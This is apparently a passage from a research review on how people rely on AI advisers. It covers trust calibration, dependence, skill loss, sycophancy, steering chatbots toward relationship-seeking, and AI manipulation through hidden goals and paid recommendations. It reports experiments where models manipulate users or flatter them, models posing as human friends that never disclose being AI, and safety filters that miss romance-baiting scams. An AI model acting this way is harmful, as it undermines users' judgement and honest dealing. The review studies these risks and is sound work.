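Participants had little reason to be careful because they earned nothing extra for correct answers. Conversations in Experiment 1 lasted 1.2 minutes on average. The first three experiments used psychology students at one American university. Experiment 4 recruited a broader group of adults but included feedback in every condition. The advisers' errors were also deliberate and well argued, unlike many mistakes chatbots make in ordinary use.

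People can err in the other direction when they earn money for accuracy and the adviser can't argue. Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Seven artificial advisers each gave a judgement and a confidence rating but no reasons. Some had higher or lower accuracy than the participant, some had higher or lower confidence, and one copied the participant's pattern of performance. Participants worked with each adviser for 54 rounds and saw the correct answer after every round.

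Zonca and colleagues compared participants' decisions with those of a statistical model that made the best possible use of the same information. Participants adjusted to each adviser's quality and usually became more accurate, but they gave their own judgement too much weight. This bias reduced their accuracy most with the better advisers. It remained in a second experiment, where the researchers told participants in advance how accurate they and each adviser were, so not knowing the adviser's accuracy can't fully explain it.

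The two studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but an AI that only stated its answer persuaded far fewer people than one that could discuss it, which suggests that the ability to argue is a large part of it. If so, people may rely on a fluent chatbot more than its accuracy justifies, and on a plain statistical tool less. Both studies used set tasks, and *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) notes that researchers still know little about how people adjust their trust in everyday use after a chatbot makes something up.

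### Choosing an adviser that agrees

People can also respond to an adviser's track record by choosing a different adviser. Jaquiery and Yeung ran nine experiments in which 360 people got to know two computerised advisers and then chose between them in each round. Participants either judged which of two boxes contained more dots or estimated the dates of twentieth-century events.

| Choice | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
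|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the more accurate adviser over the less accurate one | 57% | 45% | 67% |
| Picked the adviser that agreed more over the one that agreed less | 61% | 63% | 52% |
| Picked the accurate adviser over the agreeing one | 54% | 49% | 83% |

Figures between 45% and 54% did not differ significantly from an even split. With feedback, people strongly preferred accurate advisers. Without it, they leaned towards the adviser that agreed with them more, unless the other adviser was accurate. In that case, they did not favour the agreeing adviser on average, but individuals differed widely, with some always picking the accurate adviser and others always picking the agreeing one.

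An adviser's agreement is a reasonable clue to its reliability only if the adviser forms its opinion independently. A sycophantic chatbot will often agree with people whether or not they are right, so anyone who judges it by how often it agrees will overrate it.

Personal dilemmas have no answer key, so people may have to judge an adviser by whether it shares their conclusions or their reasons. Park and colleagues tried to separate the two. They first measured each participant's values with a questionnaire and used the results to infer which option the participant would favour in each dilemma. In one, the choice was between a friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work. For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, the three AI advisers replied as follows:

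- One recommended the party because being there shows care, matching both the inferred decision and the person's values.
- Another recommended the party because it would help the person's reputation, matching only the decision.
- The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself, matching only the values.

When participants chose which adviser they would ask about a similar decision, they picked the one that matched only their values 40% of the time, the one that matched both their values and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may welcome a different conclusion if it starts from what they care about.

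The numbers don't establish this. Two of the three advisers recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. Participants who wanted that option could split their choices between two advisers, while those who wanted the other option had only one. When advisers made the same recommendation, sharing the participant's values made no clear difference (31% against 29%). The researchers also never asked participants what they would have decided, so some may have picked the third adviser because it agreed with their actual decision.

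The third adviser's lead disappeared when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, such as screening job candidates or replying to an apology. They had to choose without seeing what the advisers would say. Preferences shifted towards the adviser that had matched both their values and the inferred decision, though none was clearly ahead. People with stronger value preferences were also more likely to refuse all three. When the task was to draft a reply to a friend, the group with the strongest preferences chose to do without an AI 41% of the time, compared with 16% for the group with the weakest.

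## When does taking an AI's advice become dependence on it?

Everyone believes many things on other people's word. In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor, though he has no evidence of his own for either. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. A patient who can't interpret a heart scan may have good reason to think that a cardiologist can, and that is reason enough to believe the cardiologist, even if the patient could never follow the cardiologist's reasoning. People who insisted on working everything out for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

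Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't know how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. So the student with two job offers isn't necessarily making a mistake by taking the chatbot's word about share options.

### When dependence becomes a problem

People who can't check an expert's reasons can often still check whether the expert is reliable. Hardwig, for example, would ask other doctors about a cardiologist, which would still leave him depending on experts, but on several instead of one. This doesn't work when someone has no way to find out who is reliable. An expert's bias also matters more to a layperson, who has to accept arguments that the expert's colleagues could test.

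Hardwig adds that people can choose to think for themselves about some subjects, but not all. They lose that choice if they lose the skill it requires. His account therefore suggests three measurable conditions under which dependence on an adviser is likely to do harm.

| Condition | How researchers could measure it |
|---|---|
| The person can't check the adviser | Mix wrong advice with right advice, offer a second source, and count how many errors people catch and how much good advice they reject |
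| The person has nobody else to ask | Record whom people consult over several weeks, then remove the AI and see whether they ask someone else, delay the decision or decide alone |
| The person loses their own skill | Randomly assign people to practise with or without the AI, then test everyone unaided, both immediately and months later |

How often someone follows an AI's advice is a poor measure of whether they judge it critically, still talk to other people and can manage without it. A student might follow a chatbot's advice every week but still notice its mistakes, talk to the lecturer and be able to read a contract without help. Another might ask it only once a year but believe whatever it says and tell nobody.

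In Jones and colleagues' study, participants who received no feedback followed an AI that was always wrong as readily as one that was always right. But they were answering set questions, and people may be more careful with decisions about their own lives.

### Acting on advice from one conversation

Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues recruited 2,302 people in the UK to test whether people act on an AI's personal advice (*People readily follow personal advice from AI*, 2025). Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

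The control group's figure shows how readily people report following a chatbot's advice even after a casual chat. The hobby chatbot also gave suggestions, so many of those reports may be true, but a suggestion to try a new recipe is easier to follow than advice to change jobs. The study had no human advisers, so it can't show whether 75.6% is high, and people might have followed a friend's advice as often or more often.

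Luettgau and colleagues also gave the chatbot personal information about some participants, including their answers to questions about their problem. This raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Other instructions, such as to give practical steps or put safety first, made no clear difference.

Luettgau and colleagues found that people followed a chatbot's advice at similar rates whether it was trivial or consequential. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it. The researchers conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the stakes. That would be a fault only if the advice got worse as the stakes rose, and they found no sign that harmful advice was more common in serious cases. Their safety check flagged 0.09% of the chatbot's messages as potentially harmful and replaced them before participants saw them. Most of the problems were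 fairly minor, so the study provides little evidence about people in a crisis.

The advice brought no lasting gain in well-being. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed hobbies, but by the follow-up the two groups felt the same. People who followed the advice reported greater improvements than those who didn't, but this was also true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to change something in their lives are more likely both to act on advice and to feel better.

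These results show substantial reliance after a single conversation, but not necessarily dependence. Someone would count as having followed the chatbot's suggestion whether they acted on it without asking anyone else or discussed it with a spouse and a doctor first.

### How to make a chatbot seek a relationship

Dependence may take longer than 20 minutes to develop. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month and varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a bond with them.

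The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta. As the model processes text, it turns it into long lists of numbers that determine which words it is likely to produce next. The researchers collected about 16,000 pairs of replies, each with one reply that sought a relationship and one that avoided it. They used these to train another list of numbers, called a steering vector. Adding it to the model's own numbers made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely:

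steered numbers = original numbers + *λ* × steering vector

When the multiplier *λ* is 0, the model behaves as usual. At 1 it jokes, expresses emotions, talks about itself and may claim to have had human experiences, and at −1 it is cold and formal. A written instruction to be friendly gives less precise control, and a user can undo it by asking the model to behave more like a tool. In the researchers' tests, the steered model hardly changed its manner when users asked for this.

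Kirk and colleagues ran two trials with 3,534 British adults in total. In the longer one, 2,028 people signed up to talk with the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the shorter one, 1,506 people had one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five settings from −1 to 1, and to either discuss emotional and personal topics or debate UK policy. Half of the participants had a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations.

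### Liking the chatbot less and wanting it more

The table shows average differences in the four-week trial, in points on scales from 0 to 100. The middle column compares the two relationship-seeking settings with the two relationship-avoiding ones, so it shows the effect of a warm chatbot relative to a cold one rather than an ordinary one.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking against relationship-avoiding | Emotional topics against policy topics |
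|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | no clear difference |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| How helpful it was | no clear difference | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance on it | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

People liked moderately relationship-seeking chatbots best and grew most attached to them at a setting of 0.5. At a setting of 1, the chatbot put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models from 2023 to 2025 and found that newer models were more relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model matched a setting of 0.28, about halfway between the unsteered model and 0.5.

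Psychologists who study addiction separate liking (the pleasure an experience gives) from wanting (the urge to continue it). People with a gambling problem may crave the next bet even as they enjoy betting less. Kirk and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by about 1.9 points a week across all settings, and somewhat faster with relationship-seeking chatbots.

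Most of that growth came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot for good. In earlier weeks, the same question had been about a weekend break. Some of the increase may therefore be ordinary regret at an ending, which people can feel even about a holiday or television series they had started to tire of.

Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their personal trends and found that 23% wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, which they describe as a sign of dependency forming. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because it is lower than chance would predict. About 68% of participants came to want the chatbot more and about 41% came to like it less, so about 28% would show both trends if the two were unrelated.

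The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics, one more person showed it for every 11.

### Did people come to rely on its advice?

Kirk and colleagues measured reliance with two statements, one about having used the chatbot's information or acted on its advice that week, and one about wishing to discuss problems or decisions with it between sessions. A relationship-seeking manner raised the combined score by 2.7 points, a barely statistically significant increase. This fits the single-session experiments, in which warmth had a weak and inconsistent effect on reliance.

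The topic mattered about three times as much. People who discussed emotional and personal matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, and the gap grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of that gap may have little to do with dependence, because someone who has talked about a difficult boss has advice to act on the next day, while someone who has debated housing policy usually doesn't. This explains the widening less well, since the kinds of topic stayed the same throughout.

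The second statement is closer to dependence than the first because it describes missing the chatbot when facing a decision. The researchers combined the two, so readers can't tell from the score whether people missed the chatbot more or just used more of its suggestions.

A month with a relationship-seeking chatbot did not measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health. Those who discussed emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than those who discussed policy. In a smaller experiment, reported in *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), 52 students in Singapore chatted with ChatGPT as a friend for five days and kept a journal for another five. Their self-esteem was higher after journaling than after chatting. The researchers took no measurements before the first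 week, so the difference could mean either that journaling raised self-esteem or that chatting lowered it.

When Kirk and colleagues steered a model to be more relationship-seeking, it also became more sycophantic in automated tests, with scores rising from 36.9% at a setting of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. A person who grows attached to such a chatbot may therefore be relying on an adviser that is less likely to tell them they are wrong, so it matters whether they keep asking other people who could correct them.

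### Do people stop asking other people?

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked about this directly. They had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, another's had access to their earlier conversations, and a third's had a profile based on a long survey they had filled in.

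Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session and came to see it as more competent and useful. These changes were about the same in all three groups, so repeated use mattered more for closeness than personalisation did. Kirk and colleagues had also found that giving a chatbot a memory made little difference to most of their results. At first, participants with a personalised chatbot were less willing to take its advice than those without one, perhaps because it seemed presumptuous for a stranger to know so much about them. Their willingness rose over the five days, as it did in the group without personalisation.

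Before and after the study, participants rated how comfortable they would be asking a chatbot, an acquaintance, a friend or an expert for advice. Akbulut and colleagues report that participants in the group without personalisation and the group whose chatbot had a memory became less comfortable asking all three kinds of people. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts stayed about the same. By the end, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking any of the human advisers.

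The researchers suggest that a chatbot with a ready-made profile seems more like a machine, so people are less likely to treat it as a substitute for a person. Their results give this little support, because the survey group felt just as close to its chatbot as the other groups did. The difference between the survey group and the group without personalisation was also clear only for experts, and was not quite significant for friends.

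More importantly, everyone in the study used a chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether the chatbot reduced people's comfort with asking others. Thinking about strained relationships and personal boundaries for five days might, on its own, make anyone warier of confiding in people.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with 1,364 Americans. Over three weeks, most of them had 12 conversations about personal matters with a chatbot that was sycophantic, neutral or challenging. The topics involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

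People generally preferred to ask close friends and family for advice, but the sycophantic chatbot reduced that preference by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They spent as much time with other people as users of the neutral chatbot did, and felt no less understood by those people.

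The most likely explanation is that the sycophantic chatbot changed what people compared their friends with. Its users felt it understood them almost as well as the people in their lives did, and this narrower gap statistically accounted for much of the drop in satisfaction. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot led participants to expect that a friend, partner or relative would need more effort to understand them. They were also more likely to feel they had already talked about the problem enough.

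This second feeling may matter more for dependence. The student who has spent an hour with an agreeable chatbot might skip the lecturer's office because the question feels settled. However, the effects were small, and the researchers measured what people felt inclined to do, not whom they asked. They also compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, which isolates the effect of sycophancy but doesn't show the effect of using AI for advice in general.

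Letting users choose a less agreeable chatbot might not help much. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### How human advisers react

People who still ask other people for advice may get less help if they mention the chatbot. *Using AI to verify human advice could damage your professional relationships* (Setionago, 2026) describes four experiments by Gerri Spassova of Monash University and Mauricio Palmeira of the University of South Florida on how advisers respond to clients who also consult an AI. Each experiment had roughly 180 to 300 participants. Those in the first had worked as advisers, while those in the other three only imagined doing so.

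In all four experiments, participants were less motivated to work with a client who had also consulted an AI than with one who had consulted another person. They also thought the client was less competent and less warm. Monash University's *Revealed* describes one scenario in which a travel agent spends an hour helping a client who then books the trip elsewhere. Participants were less willing to spend time on that client's next trip if the client had booked with an AI agent rather than a human one. The travel agent lost the sale either way, so lost income can't explain the difference.

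Spassova and Palmeira attribute this reaction to advisers thinking AI is far inferior to them and feeling insulted when a client treats the two as comparable. The reaction persisted even when the client had used the AI only for background information. Spassova expects it to be weaker when the adviser and client have a long history, but the experiments didn't test this. A lecturer who has known the student for three years and earns nothing from the decision might be curious about the chatbot's answer or hurt by the question.

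Spassova recommends that, for now, clients don't tell their advisers that they have consulted an AI. Keeping quiet may protect the relationship, but it makes the human adviser less useful as a check. If the student hides the chatbot's argument about company shares, the lecturer can't point out what is wrong with it, and the student has no good way to choose between their two opinions.

Clients seem more forgiving when the adviser is the one using AI, although the evidence is limited. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Draper and colleagues, 2026), 77 people planned their courses with a simulated academic adviser. When the adviser made no mistakes, using an AI to check the timetable did not significantly lower participants' view of the adviser's expertise. Participants were less willing to return to an adviser who made a mistake and then asked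 the AI to check the work, even though the AI caught the mistake. With five versions of the adviser and only 77 participants, the study could easily have missed smaller effects.

### Does using AI weaken people's own skills?

In several recent experiments, people used an AI for a while and were then tested without it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set, with 1,222 Americans, and reported it in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. One group answered fraction or reading questions with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and another answered the same questions without it. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions. Participants could skip any question and faced no penalty for wrong answers.

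| Final three questions | Solved, after using AI | Solved, without AI throughout | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, without AI throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but anyone with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This removed about a quarter of the group without AI and only 3% of the group with it, which left the group without AI stronger on average. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people before anyone had access to the AI. The gap in correct answers shrank to 6 percentage points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

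How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. People who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those choices may reflect differences in motivation. The few who ignored it solved 89%, even though they had no more help than the group without access.

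*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked an AI for help more often when that help was cheaper. Those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, and their skill improved more if they had done more of the reasoning themselves. Their scores with the AI also made them look more capable than they later proved to be. People who judge their own ability by work they did with an AI could likewise overestimate it, and not notice a weakness until they have to work alone.

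Using AI can also improve how well people later perform without it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares two experiments with opposite results. Shen and Tamkin (2026) found that software engineers who used AI while learning a new programming library scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Contractor and Reyes (2026) found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gains were concentrated among people who asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage once they no longer had access.

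Most of these experiments are about people failing to build skills rather than losing skills they already have. Liu and colleagues tested people minutes after taking the AI away, so the effect might disappear by the next day or grow with months of use. On the loss of existing skills, they cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had used AI during colonoscopies, but it was observational, so it can't rule out other causes.

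The experiments also tested fractions, reading, puzzles and programming, which have right answers. They didn't test judgments such as whether to take a job offer or whether an adviser is talking sense. Akbulut and colleagues found no difference between personalised and ordinary chatbots in their effect on people's confidence in their ability to handle problems, but people can feel capable without judging well.

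If the pattern carries over to personal decisions, what the student asks the chatbot may matter more than how often they use it. An answer about which job to take is useful once. If the student instead asks how share options work and what could make them worthless, they might be better able to read the next contract and to notice when a chatbot or a lecturer gets one wrong.

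## How can a trusted AI adviser be turned against the person it advises?

If a chatbot misreads a clause about share options, a student who understands share options might catch the mistake. The student is in more danger if the start-up pays the chatbot's owner for recommendations. The chatbot's good answers in the past then make the paid-for answer easier to believe.

### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

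The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) separates manipulation from two other kinds of influence. Rational persuasion gives people reasons, while coercion forces or threatens them. Philosophers disagree about what manipulation itself is, and most of their accounts fall into three groups:

- It gets around a person's reasoning, for example by concealing the influence or the motive behind it.
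- It tricks a person into false beliefs, misplaced emotions or bad reasons that look like good ones.
- It puts pressure on a person without going as far as coercion, for example through nagging or emotional blackmail.

Each account misses some cases. A teenager who nags a parent for a phone isn't hiding anything or tricking anyone, and someone who plants a false belief may apply no pressure. Appealing to feelings isn't always manipulative, since a graphic picture of what smoking does can help people take a real danger seriously.

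Manipulation, in most cases, means influencing people by weakening or getting around their ability to judge the reasons for a choice, through deception, a hidden aim or pressure. If the chatbot tells the student that the start-up's shares could become valuable but may well end up worthless, and then recommends the start-up, it is persuading the student with reasons the student can weigh. If it leaves out the risk because the start-up has paid for the recommendation, it is manipulating the student, even if everything it writes is true.

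*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two harms. Manipulation always harms the process of deciding, because it interferes with the person's judgement. It harms the outcome only if it succeeds and the person ends up worse off. If the start-up turned out to be the better job, the student would have suffered only the first harm.

### Hidden aims without obvious tricks

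The same researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. Some discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to the same model when it had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them. The rest read cards whose arguments favoured one side.

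In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it had instructions to use them, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. Both versions changed participants' beliefs more often than the cards did, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On other topics, however, the version with instructions to manipulate strengthened more people's views about investments and reversed more people's preferences about supplements than the version with only the hidden goal.

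Someone who watches only for guilt trips and false deadlines could therefore miss much of a chatbot's influence. But the experiments don't show how much of that influence was manipulation, because Akbulut and colleagues counted every change of mind, including those caused by good arguments. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so findings from one country may not apply to another.

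### When the adviser profits from one answer

An adviser has a conflict of interest if it, or the company behind it, gains from a particular answer. Greubel and colleagues tested the effect of such a conflict on a decision with a correct answer. Participants chose how much to pay into an index fund (a fund that follows a market index) in each of six rounds, and then picked one of two providers. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. Provider B took 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value. Both funds followed the same index, so only the fees mattered:

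final value = (payment − commission) × (1 − management fee) × market growth

For someone who pays in 45 units a round, Provider A leaves 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 units before growth, and Provider B leaves 39 × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone who pays in 100 units, Provider A leaves 89.2 and Provider B leaves 91.2. Regardless of how the market performs, Provider A is better for payments up to 66 units and Provider B is better for larger ones.

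The researchers randomly assigned each adviser a fund to promote. One chatbot, built on GPT-5 mini, appeared as a neutral AI adviser. Another appeared as the bank's adviser, and participants learned that the bank could earn a bonus from their choice. Human advisers received £2.50 if the investor chose the fund they were assigned.

| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
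|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Ordinary participant on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial adviser on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and cut it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. The same model identified the better fund 99% of the time when the researchers simply asked it to, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its bad advice.

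These two effects nearly cancel out. If the neutral chatbot promotes each fund equally often, about 61% of people choose the better one, slightly fewer than the 64% who choose it on their own. The chatbot strongly influenced people's choices but did not improve them on average.

Disclosing the bank's interest did not detectably reduce its chatbot's influence. But participants weren't told which fund would earn the bank a bonus or how large the bonus was. They had to work out that it was probably the fund the chatbot recommended, so a notice that named the fund might work better.

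The chatbots influenced choices more than ordinary participants on commission did, both when promoting the better fund and when promoting the worse one. The evidence that chatbots are more persuasive than professionals is weaker, because professionals did about as well when promoting the worse fund and only 200 investors received professional advice.

When Provider B was the better choice, 87.7% of people chose correctly without advice, but only about 48% did when a chatbot argued for Provider A. Greubel and colleagues see this as a reason to doubt that financial knowledge is enough protection. But many of those who chose correctly without advice may have just followed a simple rule, picking the lower management fee, that happened to give the right answer. Someone who doesn't understand why a rule works may be unable to defend it when a chatbot argues against it.

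Participants also had little reason to calculate carefully. Based on the experiment's payment rules, choosing the worse fund cost them less than ten pence on average. People might take more care with their pensions, although real fees can be harder to compare.

The chatbots were probably more influential because they argued better. People exchanged about as many messages with chatbots as with human advisers, and both kinds of adviser mostly discussed fees. GPT-5 mini rated the persuasiveness of the chatbots' advice at 6.22 out of 9 and the humans' at 4.73, and this difference accounted for much of the gap in influence. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice, so the rating is partly circular, but a model from another company gave similar results.

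Provider A charges a lower commission and Provider B charges a lower management fee, so an adviser could promote either fund without lying by presenting one fee as if it alone determined which fund was cheaper. Checking whether each statement is true would not expose this. An investor would have to notice what was missing and do the full calculation.

### A friend who recommends an investment

Romance-baiting scammers imitate mentors by faking experience, goodwill and a lasting relationship. They befriend or court a victim online for weeks, pose as successful investors who can offer guidance, and then steer the victim to a fraudulent investment platform.

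Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations. Traffickers had forced many of them to write the messages. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, for example to translate messages or draft replies. The researchers heard of no scam that ran entirely without people, and experienced staff still handled the requests for money.

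The researchers tested whether an AI could win a victim's trust. They had 22 volunteers text two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over a week. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI. The other was a university recruit with six hours of training in scammers' methods. Both kept the friendship platonic, and on the last day each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

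Volunteers trusted the AI more than the human partner, and 46% installed the app the AI suggested, compared with 18% for the human's suggestion. The AI scored clearly higher on emotional trust and felt connection, but its lead on perceived reliability was not statistically significant. One volunteer described the AI as "a very good listener", and volunteers typically sent it more than twice as many messages as they sent the human.

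The percentages correspond to about ten and four people, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The AI recommended a productivity app while the human partners recommended a puzzle app, and some volunteers may have found one more useful. The human partners were also not real scammers, who have months of practice and often face threats if they fail. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

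The volunteers trusted someone they believed was a human friend. A false identity is part of the deception in a scam, but the experiment doesn't show how far people would trust a companion they knew to be an AI.

Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) describes a real network that used language models to run fake dating profiles and pose as investment experts and police officers. These roles exploit people's affection and their trust in expertise and authority.

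### An adviser that always takes your side

An AI can also mislead people without anyone planning it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on requests for advice and descriptions of people's behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. They also sided with the writer of a post in 51% of cases where users of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong.

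The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an affirming or critical chatbot.

People who discussed a real conflict with the affirming chatbot felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right than those who used the critical one. They were also 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts. People rated the affirming chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. Its replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often, which may help explain why its users were less willing to make amends.

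These comparisons can't show how much harm affirmation does on its own, because no group received a neutral reply. The affirming chatbot may have made people more stubborn, the critical one may have made them more conciliatory, or both may have happened. Nobody knew who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some people who became surer they were right may well have been right.

Maier and colleagues also object that the comparison with humans relied mostly on Reddit, where people tend to be argumentative. Their own donation experiment avoids this problem because the human advisers were participants in the same live chats. ChatGPT still affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. Chatbots therefore seem more sycophantic than people, although in that experiment their agreement had no clear effect on donations.

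Whether sycophancy counts as manipulation depends on the definition. Many philosophers require an intention to influence, and a developer may only have intended to make a chatbot that users like. But if training rewards answers that users rate highly, it can also reward flattery. Because people prefer a chatbot that affirms them, the developer has little commercial reason to change it.

### Why agreement lowers people's guard

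The more participants in Maier and colleagues' study felt that an adviser agreed with and reassured them, the less manipulative they thought it was. The correlation was nearly the same for AI advisers (−0.41) and human ones (−0.40).

This judgement is often reasonable, because an adviser that endorses a person's plan isn't trying to change it, and most people think of manipulation as pushing someone towards something they didn't want. But agreement can still do harm by making a bad plan feel sound, and without disagreement people might not look for a motive. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described the affirming chatbots as "objective" or "fair", and affirmation had a stronger effect on those who thought their adviser more objective.

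Suspicion can protect people from an adviser's influence, as it did when DiGiuseppe and Robison warned people about ChatGPT's political bias. If agreement lowers resistance, a chatbot could agree with the student about a difficult flatmate and a disappointing exam, and the student would then resist less when it recommends an employer that pays the chatbot's owner. Nobody has tested this combination. People who already trust an adviser may also remember it as more agreeable, which could explain the correlation between agreement and trust.

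### What disclosure and checking can do

The simplest safeguard is to tell people that they are talking to an AI, but experiments have found mixed results on whether such labels make the AI less persuasive. In Cheng and colleagues' second experiment, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but the reply affected their judgement just as much. Labels also depend on the operator being honest about using an AI. When Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial models in the role of a human friend, the models never disclosed that they were AI, so asking a suspicious contact whether it is an AI is not a reliable check.

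Disclosing a conflict of interest has also had disappointing results. Greubel and colleagues report their own result with the bank and cite Salvi and colleagues (2026), who found that persuasive chatbots led people to choose more sponsored products and that disclosing the sponsorship did not significantly reduce this effect. The warning in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment worked, however, perhaps because it specified the direction of the bias. The experiments differed in many other ways, so this explanation needs a direct test.

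Liao and Sundar's experiment with a button for checking health advice gives some support for adding friction, a step that slows people down. But a check helps only if it is independent of the adviser. If the button sends the student to another page run by the same company, that page could repeat the paid-for recommendation.

Safety filters can miss manipulation that looks like kindness. Gressel and colleagues ran 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations through three commercial filters, and none correctly identified the scam. One filter flagged almost a fifth of the conversations, but for unrelated reasons, such as mistaking affectionate teasing for harassment. The researchers suggest looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as quick intimacy followed by talk of money, but they haven't shown that this works. Such a check would also have to avoid flagging ordinary couples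 who discuss their finances.

### What the law requires

Since August 2026, as Greubel and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act has generally required providers to tell users that they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. This rule doesn't require providers to say whose interests the AI serves. The Act also bans manipulative or deceptive AI, but only if it seriously impairs people's decisions and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the ban depends largely on the outcome, so it may not cover a chatbot that manipulates many people but harms each of them only slightly.

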